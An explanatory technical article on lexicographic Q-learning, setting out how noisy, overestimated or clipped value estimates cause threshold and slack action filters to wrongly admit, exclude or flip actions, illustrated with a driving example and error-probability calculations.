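# Noisy and overestimated values in prioritized Q-learning: how they disturb the filtering of actions, and which remedies help

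## How does prioritized Q-learning decide which actions are allowed?

Prioritized Q-learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods for agents that have several objectives in a fixed order of importance. Researchers more often call it lexicographic Q-learning, after the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. An agent that drives a car might put avoiding collisions first and speed second. At each decision, the agent discards the actions whose expected safety falls below a sharp cutoff, then takes the fastest of those that remain. It estimates expected safety from experience, and the estimates contain both random errors and a systematic upward bias. When an estimate is close to the cutoff, even a small error can change whether the agent allows that action.

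### Learning the value of an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, s, takes an action, a, and receives a numerical reward, r, and the next state, s′. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total of these discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knew the true Q-values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

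In practice it has only an estimate, Q̂(s, a), where the hat distinguishes the estimate from the true value. Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ in the next state. The sum r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) is the learning target, a new estimate of the action's value that combines the reward just received with the best estimate from the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Suppose a manoeuvre's safety estimate is −0.10, the car completes the step without a collision (r = 0), and the best safety estimate in the next state is −0.05. With γ = 0.9 the target is −0.045, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −0.0945.

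The estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks gradually towards zero. The agent therefore occasionally takes a random action. Its greedy policy leaves out this exploration and chooses actions using only the current estimates.

In small problems, a table holds one estimate for each pair of state and action. Larger problems need a neural network, called a deep Q-network, that computes the estimates from a description of the state. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its output closer to the target, and adjusting them for one state also changes the estimates for others.

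### Several objectives in order

With several objectives, the environment returns one reward for each, and the agent keeps a separate function Q̂ᵢ for each objective i. The simplest approach is to take a weighted sum of the rewards, which reduces the problem to ordinary Q-learning, but good weights are hard to find. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) gives this difficulty as a main reason for using a priority order in a driving agent that had to weigh collisions, traffic rules, comfort and travel time. Weighted sums can also miss balanced solutions when the set of best available trade-offs is not convex, because for any choice of weights, one of the more extreme solutions scores higher (Dornheim, 2022, *gTLO*).

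Ranking objectives by priority removes the need to weight them against each other. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do simulated household tasks, such as cooking soup, with finishing the task as the first priority and making as few decisions as possible as the second. Multiplying the second reward by any positive constant would not change how policies ranked, so the researchers had no weight to tune.

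Under a strict priority order, however, the lower objectives rarely affect the choice of action, because they only break exact ties on the top objective, and two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. Exact ties do occur in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, where many moves lead to the same result. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) tested a strict ordering on this game, with the result first and the length of the game second. The two-objective learner, which used a dynamic programming method related to Q-learning, won in fewer moves than a learner that optimized only the result.

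For other problems, they proposed capping the top objective at a level that is good enough. In their example, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food, and while it eats from one, a thief may empty the other. If any amount of food above what the donkey needs to survive counts the same, many policies tie on the first objective, and the donkey can choose the one among them that loses the fewest plates.

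### The threshold filter and the slack filter

This cutoff is the origin of the threshold filter. Write A₀(s) for all the actions available in state s, and Aᵢ(s) for the actions that remain after the filters of objectives 1 to i. The remaining actions form the admissible set. The threshold filter for objective i keeps every action whose estimate reaches a fixed number τᵢ:

Aᵢ(s) = { a in Aᵢ₋₁(s) : Q̂ᵢ(s, a) ≥ τᵢ }

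If no action reaches the threshold for an objective, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate for that objective, choosing among those that passed all the more important filters. Less important objectives then have no influence. Gábor and colleagues' cutoff has the same effect without a special rule. They compare actions by the smaller of Q̂ᵢ(s, a) and τᵢ, so all actions that reach the threshold tie, and if none does, the action with the highest estimate ranks first.

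A threshold may also apply to the total reward of a whole episode. The agent then has to add the reward it has already earned to Q̂ before comparing the result with the threshold. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, using a running sum of expected rewards that they also include in the state.

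The slack filter has no fixed number. It keeps every action whose estimate lies within a tolerance δᵢ of the best one still available:

Aᵢ(s) = { a in Aᵢ₋₁(s) : Q̂ᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Q̂ᵢ(s, a′) − δᵢ }, with the maximum over a′ in Aᵢ₋₁(s)

The best action always passes, so the set is never empty. The slack form comes from work on planning, where the agent knows the workings of its environment in advance; Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Li and Czarnecki brought prioritized Q-learning to deep networks for urban driving, and adopted slack there because they found the networks' estimates too inaccurate for a fixed threshold. (They write the tolerance as a negative τ that they add to the best value, which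 amounts to the same thing.)

The choice of filter also depends on what the designer wants. In Tercan and Prabhu's illustration, a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, and one who will accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest has a slack. The second traveller's tolerance is a fraction of the best value. When values are negative, the designer has to calculate the slack from the best value's absolute size. Simply multiplying a best value of −0.05 by 0.8 would give a cutoff of −0.04, and even the best action falls below that.

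With either filter, the agent chooses an action in the same way:

1. It starts with every action available in the state.
2. It looks up the most important objective's estimates for these actions and drops the actions that fail the filter.
3. It repeats this with the next objective, using only the actions that are left. A slack filter now measures from the best of these, even if a discarded action had a higher estimate.
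4. At the last objective it takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example with a tolerance of δ = 0.3. The best estimate for the first objective is 0, so the cutoff is −0.3, and actions a and c pass. The algorithm sets the tolerance to zero for the second objective, so it selects c, which has the higher estimate there.

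Each objective passes only the set of remaining actions to the next. Li and Czarnecki note the advantage that a hand-written rule can replace a learned objective, as long as it returns a set of acceptable actions. Exploration can also follow the order of priority, since an agent exploring to improve speed can draw its random action from those the safety filter has kept. The drawback is that the set does not record how narrowly an action passed or failed. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) applies the same cascade to a robot's candidate movements, ranked by computed costs. There too, a candidate rejected at one level cannot return by doing well at a lower one. The method uses tolerances to prevent small differences between noisy costs from determining which candidates are rejected.

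### A driving example

A car is approaching a junction and has four possible actions. Its first objective is safety, with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and its second is speed. If discounting is slight, a safety value of −0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of a collision. The values below contain no estimation error.

| Action | Safety value | Speed value | Threshold τ = −0.15 | Slack δ = 0.08 (cutoff −0.13) |
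|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.05 | 1 | passes | passes |
| Hold speed | −0.06 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Merge slowly | −0.10 | 3 | passes | passes |
| Merge fast | −0.19 | 4 | fails | fails |

Braking is the safest action, so the slack cutoff is −0.05 − 0.08 = −0.13. Both filters allow the first three actions, and the car chooses the fastest of them, which is to merge slowly. Under a strict ordering with no tolerance, it would brake, because braking scores 0.01 higher on safety than holding speed, and the speed values would not affect the choice. A weighted sum could also lead to a slow merge, but only if the designer made one unit of safety worth between about 11 and 25 units of speed. With a lower weight on safety the car would merge fast, and with a higher one it would hold its speed or brake.

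The filters agree here because of the numbers chosen. If heavier traffic lowered every safety value by 0.12, the values would run from −0.17 for braking to −0.31 for a fast merge. No action would reach the threshold, so the car would brake, as the least dangerous choice. The slack cutoff would fall with the best value to −0.25, so the car would still merge slowly, with a safety value of −0.22. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the designer cares about the absolute risk or about the extra risk the car takes to go faster.

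### The filter in the learning target

The admissible set also affects what the agent learns. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum in its target over all actions in the next state. For a lower objective this would credit the agent with follow-up actions that the filter will not let it take. Gábor and colleagues therefore restricted the maximum to the actions that the more important objectives leave available in the next state:

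target for objective i = rᵢ + γᵢ · max Q̂ᵢ(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ in Aᵢ₋₁(s′)

Suppose the car earns a speed reward of 1 and arrives in a state that offers the same four actions with the same values. With γ = 0.9, the restricted target for speed is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The unrestricted target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, because it includes the value of a fast merge that the safety filter forbids. An earlier table-based method by Peter Vamplew and colleagues used the unrestricted maximum, and Dornheim notes that it still seemed to learn despite the systematic upward bias. When he trained a single network to cover many different thresholds, the bias severely damaged learning, and he returned to the restricted target.

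The top objective has nothing above it, so its target keeps the ordinary maximum. This makes its estimates independent of the other objectives but less realistic. The safety value of an action assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible from the next step on, although it will actually keep trading a little safety for speed. Ding and colleagues use a different target, in which every objective takes the value of the action that the complete selection rule would choose. In the state just described, the future part of the safety target is 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045 with the ordinary maximum and 0.9 × −0.10 = −0.09 with theirs. This difference of 0.045 exceeds the 0.03 by which the slow merge clears the slack cutoff, so the choice of target alone could decide whether an action is allowed.

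With the restricted maximum, convergence can be argued one objective at a time. The top objective's estimates settle as in ordinary Q-learning. Its admissible sets then stop changing, so learning the second objective becomes an ordinary problem with fewer actions, and the same argument applies to each later objective. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their family of algorithms converges to policies that are optimal in the strict lexicographic sense. Tercan and Prabhu object that the result requires very small slacks and so excludes the larger ones that designers often want. In their mazes, larger slacks can cause failures even when every value is exact. A relative slack wide enough to permit one detour around a bad tile permits the detour repeatedly, so the agent may never reach its goal.

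The convergence argument also requires the admissible sets to stabilize, but during training they depend on value estimates that are still changing. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error does little harm because an action wrongly ranked first must have nearly the same value as the best one. Ding and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when a threshold decides which actions are allowed. A slight error in the estimate for the highest-priority objective can move an action across the threshold, and the action the agent then takes may bring very different rewards.

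Such errors can damage the admissible set in three ways. In wrongful exclusion, the filter removes an acceptable action, such as the slow merge, and the agent gives up speed without gaining any safety the designer asked for. In wrongful admission, an unacceptable action stays in the set, and the agent will take it if it does well on the lower objectives, as the fast merge does on speed. In chatter, small changes in the estimates move an action back and forth across the cutoff, so the admissible set, or the action the agent chooses from it, keeps changing from one update to the next.

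## Where do noise and upward bias in the estimates come from?

Four things push a learned estimate away from the true Q-value. Outcomes are random, and an agent with a constant learning rate never fully averages out the randomness. The maximum in the learning target tends to select actions the agent currently overrates. When a neural network estimates the values, errors in one state spread to similar states. The original 1998 method also caps values at the threshold during learning, which pushes estimates down.

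### Random outcomes and a constant learning rate

Take the slow merge from the driving example, with a true safety value of −0.10, and suppose for simplicity that every merge ends the episode, either safely or in a collision. The agent then observes a return of −1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new return G. After n merges, as *Leveraging the Variance of Return Sequences for Exploration Policy* (2020) shows by repeated substitution, the estimate is

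Q̂ₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ Q̂₀ + α · [ Gₙ + (1 − α) Gₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)² Gₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ G₁ ]

The influence of the starting value Q̂₀ fades as training continues, but the latest return always has weight α, so the estimate keeps changing.

To find out how much it moves, let σ² be the variance of a single return and V the variance of the estimate. The new return is independent of the old estimate, so an update turns V into (1 − α)²V + α²σ². In the long run V stops changing, and setting the two equal gives

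V = α²σ² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = α / (2 − α) · σ²

Engineers use the same formula to monitor factory output. The lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive it by summing the squared weights and include a factor of 1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ for the early period, before the variance reaches its final level.

For the slow merge, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = 0.1, the estimate has a long-run variance of about 0.0047 and a standard deviation of 0.069. The true value of −0.10 is only 0.05 above the threshold of −0.15 and 0.03 above the slack cutoff of −0.13, so an ordinary fluctuation is larger than either margin. A single collision lowers the estimate from −0.10 to −0.19, the true value of a fast merge, and the car then needs three safe merges to bring it back above −0.15. Lowering α to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to 0.021, roughly a third of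 its previous size, but the agent then takes about ten times as long to absorb new information.

The formula is only approximate for full Q-learning, where the target contains other estimates that also fluctuate, but the general picture still holds. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that the estimates converge to a unique probability distribution. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA*, find that the mean squared error around the true values is of order α. A smaller learning rate narrows the distribution, but no constant rate removes the spread entirely.

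A decaying learning rate can average out the noise in an estimate. *Adaptive stepsizes for recursive estimation with applications in approximate dynamic programming* (George and Powell, 2006) gives the two standard conditions. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can reach the true value from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, which damps the noise. A constant rate meets only the first condition. The rate αₙ = 1/n meets both and makes the estimate the plain average of all returns so far, with variance σ²/n. With σ = 0.3, the standard deviation after 900 returns would be 0.01.

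The plain average is the best choice only when every sample has the same mean. In Q-learning, the early targets are computed from next-state estimates that the agent has barely begun to learn, and an average gives these poor targets as much weight as later, better ones. George and Powell therefore also discuss step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^η with η between ½ and 1. They cite Q-learning experiments by Even-Dar and Mansour in which an η of about 0.85 worked best.

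### The maximum of noisy estimates

Noise of this kind has an average of zero. It becomes an upward bias when the agent takes a maximum over several noisy estimates. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate in a state is at least as high as the estimate of any particular action a:

max Q̂(s, a′) ≥ Q̂(s, a)

Taking expectations on both sides gives E[max Q̂(s, a′)] ≥ E[Q̂(s, a)]. This holds for every a, including the one with the highest expectation, so

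E[ max Q̂(s, a) ] ≥ max E[ Q̂(s, a) ]

The expected maximum of the estimates equals the maximum of their expected values only if one action always has the highest estimate, or ties for it. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The maximum is 0.1 in three cases out of four and −0.1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.05, although each estimate is correct on average. In *Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt (2010) describes the mistake as using the maximum estimated value in place of the maximum expected value. Random rewards are enough to cause this overestimation, even when the agent stores its estimates in an exact table.

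Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform on [−ε, ε]. The largest of n uniform numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Stretching that interval to run from −ε to ε turns the average into −ε + 2εn/(n + 1), which simplifies to ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The learning target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so

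bias of the target = γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With four actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3/5 = 0.054. A fast merge that leads to such a state would appear to have a safety value of −0.136 instead of −0.19, and would pass the threshold of −0.15.

The bias can also build up over several steps. If the state after next is overestimated in the same way, its bias also reaches the current estimate, multiplied by γ once more. Two steps give 0.054 + 0.9 × 0.054 ≈ 0.103, and an endless chain of such states gives 0.054/(1 − 0.9) = 0.54, more than half the range of possible safety values. This worst case requires equally good actions at every step. When one action is clearly better than the rest, the bias shrinks, and it disappears once the error intervals of the best two actions no longer overlap. Braking beats holding speed by 0.01 on safety, so errors below 0.005 would cause no bias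 in that state. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good.

Prioritized agents tend to face actions that are tied or close to tied, since a priority order is most useful when many actions are about equally good on the top objective. Zhang and colleagues show that ties make the bias worse even after long training. If the agent can reach a state with several equally good best actions, their theorem gives a bias of order √α under a constant learning rate α. Typical random errors are also of order √α, so halving either one requires a learning rate about four times smaller. Without such ties, the bias falls much faster as α shrinks. The researchers checked the prediction on a random problem with 20 states and two actions, which they altered so that both actions in every state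 had identical consequences. In the altered version, the measured bias followed the √α pattern.

Thrun and Schwartz also worked out when the bias should make learning fail in a task whose only reward is 1 at a goal. Discounting lowers values with distance from the goal, so they must rise along the path towards it. If every maximum is too high by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), the excess can outweigh the discounting, and they expect failure when γ > 1/(1 + c). For c = 0.06, the limit is 0.943. By a different calculation, errors must stay below 0.0094 for a 60-step path with five actions. They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best approximation method they tried, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker methods, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true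 value could be above 1.

Their formula assumes independent errors, which is rarely realistic. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound on the overestimate that doesn't need this assumption and holds whatever the source of the errors. If all m actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and C = 0.0033, the mean square of the uniform errors above, the overestimate is at least 0.033.

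Overestimation does not affect an ordinary Q-learning agent's behavior if it adds the same amount to every estimate, because the ranking of actions stays the same. It might affect an agent with a fixed threshold, because the added amount can lift an unacceptable action above the threshold. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this sensitivity in simulation. Double estimators reduce the bias by choosing the best next action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that some overestimation persists in the standard deep version.

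### Errors that a network shares between states

A table can in principle become exact, but a neural network has to estimate values for states it has never visited, and it can get these wrong even when outcomes are not random. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this in an experiment with no randomness. Each state had ten actions, all with the same true value, and they fitted one polynomial per action to exact values at a handful of states. Each action had a different pair of neighbouring states missing from its sample. A polynomial of degree 6 was not flexible enough to match even the sampled values. One of degree 9 matched them all but was less accurate between them. In both cases the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere, and the more flexible polynomial produced the larger overestimates.

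How a network shares its parameters determines where errors spread. In a typical deep Q-network, one part turns the state into a list of features, and a separate output for each action turns those features into a value. Similar states have similar features, so raising an action's value in one state also raises it in the other. The maximum passes on an error common to all the actions in a state without adding to it, but errors that differ between actions also create the upward bias. Neighbouring states on a path are likely to have similar errors, so successive overestimates tend to add up along the path instead of cancelling out. Thrun and Schwartz noted that such dependencies are hard to quantify, so their formula gives only a rough guide to what a network will do.

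Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that this sharing can create:

1. The agent takes action a, receives a positive reward r, and raises its estimate for a in state s.
2. The next state s′ looks similar to the network, so the estimate for a rises there as well.
3. The maximum in the learning target is now more likely to select a in s′.
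4. The target r + γ · Q̂(s′, a) is higher than before, which raises the estimate for a in s again.

If the agent replays the same step repeatedly and the maximum always selects a, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that the car can earn only once would then be valued at 10, as if the car earned it at every future step. The researchers looked for the loop in the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, and found that the best-rated action in the next state was often the one the agent had just taken. This finding supports the third step but does not show how much of the overestimation the loop causes. The loop also needs positive rewards to inflate values, so in the driving example it could inflate speed values but not safety values, whose rewards are −1 or 0.

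Bootstrapping, or learning from other estimates, then carries each error backwards. An overrated state makes the actions that lead to it look better, and part of the excess passes to earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the damage comes mainly from uneven errors, because states with larger errors look better than they are relative to the others. They measured the total effect by training deep Q-networks on 49 Atari games and comparing the estimated values with the discounted rewards that the trained agents actually collected. The networks overestimated in all 49 games, and randomness in the environment could not have been the cause because the games were deterministic. The size of the error varied widely. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply, while in *Pong* the agent overestimated slightly and still played optimally.

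### Clipping values at the threshold

Gábor and colleagues' method adds an error in the opposite direction. Comparing actions by the smaller of Q̂ and τ does no harm in itself, but the method also stores the capped values and learns from them. For a single sampled step, the target is

min( τ, r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

with the maximum over the actions that the more important objectives allow. Li and Czarnecki give several reasons why this produces estimates that are too low.

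Part of the problem remains even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. Suppose a manoeuvre brings a small safety penalty of 0.05 and leads to a state where the car is completely safe. Its true value is −0.05, well above the threshold of −0.15. But the cap makes the method store the safe state's value as −0.15. With γ = 0.9, the manoeuvre's value becomes −0.05 − 0.135 = −0.185, which is below the threshold, so the manoeuvre is rejected. The cap has removed the difference between a just acceptable state and a perfectly safe one, which earlier decisions depend on.

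Sampling makes the estimates lower still. The expected minimum is at most the minimum of the expectations, by the same argument as for the maximum with the inequality reversed. In the one-step version of the slow merge, the agent observes −1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, and the cap turns each 0 into −0.15. The average is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.235, but the correct capped value is −0.15. The same calculation gives about −0.19 for braking, −0.20 for holding speed and −0.31 for a fast merge. No action now reaches the threshold, so the car brakes, even though three of the four actions are acceptable. With these rewards, an action with any chance of a collision would average below the threshold.

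Errors in the network add a further downward bias unless they are extremely small. Consider a step with no penalty from one safe state to another. The correct capped value is τ in both, and the target is min(τ, γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)). For the target to come out at τ, the best next estimate must satisfy

max Q̂(s′, a′) ≥ τ/γ

Since τ is negative, τ/γ is slightly lower than τ, so there is a little room for error. The best next estimate can fall short of τ by at most

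τ − τ/γ = (1 − 1/γ) · τ

With γ = 0.99 and τ = −0.2, this margin is about 0.002. At γ = 0.9 it would be 0.022, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate network. An estimate that is too low by more than the margin lowers the target, but overestimates have no effect because of the cap. Errors that average zero therefore still push the target down. Only the highest estimate among the next actions has to stay within the margin, so having several safe actions gives some protection, but 0.002 is still a demanding level of accuracy for a neural network.

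With the slack filter, Li and Czarnecki could learn the uncapped values and apply the tolerance only when choosing an action. This removes the downward bias caused by clipping, but leaves the noise and the upward bias of ordinary Q-learning.

### When the objective is a cost

Many designers express safety as a cost, such as the expected number of collisions, and try to keep it low. The estimates are then biased downward instead of upward, because the learning target uses the lowest estimated cost among the next actions, and the minimum of noisy estimates is too low on average.

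| | Safety as a reward | Safety as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better values are | higher | lower |
| Threshold filter keeps actions with | Q̂ ≥ −0.15 | estimated cost ≤ 0.15 |
| Learning target uses the | highest next estimate | lowest next estimate |
| Resulting bias | upward | downward |
| Bias from clipping at the threshold | downward | upward |
| Error that can admit a dangerous action | overestimation | underestimation |

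A fast merge has a true cost of 0.19. If the estimate is 0.054 too low, its estimated cost is 0.136 and it passes a limit of 0.15, just as it passed before when its safety value was overestimated. A remedy that lowers every estimate would make this worse. With two estimates of a cost, the cautious choice is the higher one, rather than the lower one as for a reward.

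## What does an estimation error do to the set of allowed actions?

An error changes the admissible set only if it moves an action across the cutoff. The threshold filter compares each estimate with a fixed number, so each estimate must be accurate. The slack filter compares the estimates with one another, so only their differences must be accurate. An error can therefore change the result of one filter without affecting the other.

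### Errors in every action and errors in one

The error in an estimate has two parts: c, which is the same for every action in the state, and u(a), which is specific to action a.

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c + u(a)

Both parts affect the threshold filter, which keeps an action if this sum reaches τ. In the slack filter, c appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

Q(s, a) + u(a) ≥ max [ Q(s, a′) + u(a′) ] − δ

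In the driving example, the true safety values are −0.05 for braking, −0.06 for holding speed, −0.10 for a slow merge and −0.19 for a fast merge. The table shows how several errors change the two sets.

| Error in the safety estimates | Threshold filter (τ = −0.15) allows | Slack filter (δ = 0.08) allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | brake, hold speed, merge slowly | brake, hold speed, merge slowly |
| +0.05 for every action | all four | brake, hold speed, merge slowly |
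| −0.06 for every action | brake, hold speed | brake, hold speed, merge slowly |
| +0.04 for braking only | brake, hold speed, merge slowly | brake, hold speed |
| +0.07 for a fast merge only | all four | all four |
| Every estimate half its true size | all four | all four |

Adding 0.05 to every estimate raises the fast merge to −0.14, just above the threshold. The car then takes it, because it is the fastest action, and runs a 19% risk of collision when the limit is 15%. The slack filter still rejects the fast merge, because the best estimate has also risen, to 0, which raises the filter's cutoff to −0.08.

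Raising only the estimate for braking does not affect the threshold filter, because braking already passed. But it raises the slack cutoff from −0.13 to −0.09, which excludes the slow merge, at −0.10, so the car holds its speed instead. The slow merge was excluded even though its own estimate was correct, because of an error in the estimate for braking, which the car was not going to choose.

Lowering the estimate for braking by the same 0.04 has a much smaller effect. Holding speed, at −0.06, becomes the best action, and the cutoff falls only to −0.14, which leaves the set of allowed actions unchanged. The second-best action limits how far the cutoff can fall, but one large overestimate can raise it without limit. Noise therefore raises the slack cutoff on average, for the same reason that it biases the maximum in the learning target, and makes the filter stricter than the designer intended.

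The last row of the table describes an agent early in training. If all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, then after about seven updates each estimate has on average covered only half the distance to its true value. The estimated differences between actions are then also half their true size, so both filters admit the fast merge. The slack filter is protected only against errors that are equal for all actions, but here the error is proportional to the value and therefore larger for worse actions.

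Learned estimates probably contain both kinds of error. A network can misjudge a whole state, which shifts the values of all its actions together. The upward bias from taking the maximum can also raise the estimated value of a fast merge more than that of braking.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this bias can make a controller with threshold filters exceed its guaranteed limits. Their controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the designer limits the share of time that the pole and the cart may spend outside their permitted ranges. Because their networks estimate costs, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. They divide the limit on time by 1 − γ to get a threshold on total discounted cost. With their γ of 0.995, a limit of 5% becomes a cost of 10, and a cost estimate that is 1 too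 low can admit an action that exceeds the limit by half a percentage point. They used a double estimator in all their simulations, so the results do not show how much harm the uncorrected bias would have done.

### The probability of a mistake

Suppose that the error in each estimate is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The threshold filter misjudges an action when the error carries the estimate to the wrong side of τ. The error must be at least as large as the distance from the true value to the threshold, and it must point towards the threshold, so

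P(threshold filter misjudges a) = Φ( −|Q(s, a) − τ| / σ )

Suppose σ = 0.05, somewhat less than the 0.069 that a constant learning rate of 0.1 produced for the slow merge. The slow merge lies 0.05, or one standard deviation, above the threshold, so the filter wrongly excludes it with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. The fast merge lies 0.04 below the threshold, so the filter wrongly admits it with probability Φ(−0.8), or 21%. If the four errors are independent, the filter misclassifies at least one action 38% of the time. With σ = 0.02, that falls to 3%.

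We can also estimate chatter roughly from the same figures. If two snapshots of the slow merge's estimated value are taken far enough apart in training to be independent, the probability that the merge is allowed in one but not the other is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%.

In the slack filter, two estimates can be wrong. If two actions are equally good and their errors are independent, the difference between their estimates has variance σ² + σ² and standard deviation σ√2. The filter drops the first action when the second appears better by more than δ:

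P(slack filter drops a given one of two equal actions) = Φ( −δ / (σ√2) )

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, each action's chance of exclusion is Φ(−1.41), or about 8%, so the filter drops one of the two about 16% of the time. Each action's chance of exclusion rises with the number of actions, because its estimate must be within δ of the highest one. With four equally good actions, it is 18%.

If the actions are not equally good, the margin in the formula shrinks. An action whose true value is g below that of its only competitor drops out with probability Φ(−(δ − g)/(σ√2)). For the slow merge against braking, g is 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.03, and the probability at σ = 0.05 is 34%. Including the other two actions raises it further. The next table gives the results for all four actions, with those for the slack filter computed by numerical integration. It includes a fixed threshold of −0.13,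 the slack cutoff under exact estimates, because the stricter cutoff causes part of the difference between the two filters.

| Action | Correct decision | Threshold −0.15 is wrong | Threshold −0.13 is wrong | Slack 0.08 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | allow | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Hold speed | allow | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Merge slowly | allow | 16% | 27% | 46% |
| Merge fast | exclude | 21% | 12% | 8% |

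The slack filter excludes good actions more often than a fixed threshold in the same place, and admits the bad action less often, because the noisy maximum tends to set the cutoff too high. This trade-off may be acceptable for a car, but it would be less acceptable where the lower objectives matter a great deal and a small shortfall in the top one is harmless.

The slack filter makes more mistakes when the errors of different actions are independent than when they are positively correlated. If the errors of two actions have correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, the 8% in the example above falls to 2%. Positive correlation doesn't change the threshold filter's error rate for each action, but it makes mistakes on different actions more likely to happen together.

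Statisticians have used the slack rule since the 1960s to screen simulated designs. *Revisiting Subset Selection* (Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson, 2020) describes Gupta's 1965 procedure, which keeps every design whose average result lies within a fixed distance of the best average. A person then chooses among the remaining designs on secondary considerations, much as prioritized Q-learning uses the lower objectives to choose among the remaining actions. The distance is h·√2·σ/√n, where n is the number of simulation runs per design and h depends on the number of designs and on how certain the user wants to be. The factor √2 appears because the rule compares two noisy averages. Gupta's procedure guarantees that the truly best design stays in the set with at least the chosen probability. It does not guarantee that bad designs are removed, so a rule that kept every design would also meet the guarantee.

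In *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020) calculated how much data an agent needs to identify the whole set correctly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and each choice brings a random reward with no effect on later choices. The number of samples needed for an arm grows with the inverse square of its distance from the cutoff, so halving the distance quadruples the data. An arm exactly at the cutoff would require an unlimited number. This holds for both filters, but the researchers prove that the slack version is inherently harder because the agent must also find the cutoff.

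In the driving example, the slow merge passes the slack cutoff by 0.03. To confirm that it belongs in the set, the agent must establish that no action has a true safety value of −0.02 or higher, since that would raise the cutoff to at least −0.10. Braking, at −0.05, is only 0.03 below that level, so it needs as many samples as the slow merge, even though it is the safest action and clearly passes. In their lower bound, each arm's sample requirement is proportional to 1/d², where d is the smaller of its distances from the cutoff and from this second level. The four terms add up to about 3,125, compared with 1,749 for a known cutoff of −0.13, so learning the cutoff from data increases the sample requirement by almost 80%. Q-learning is harder still, because its learning targets shift as other estimates change.

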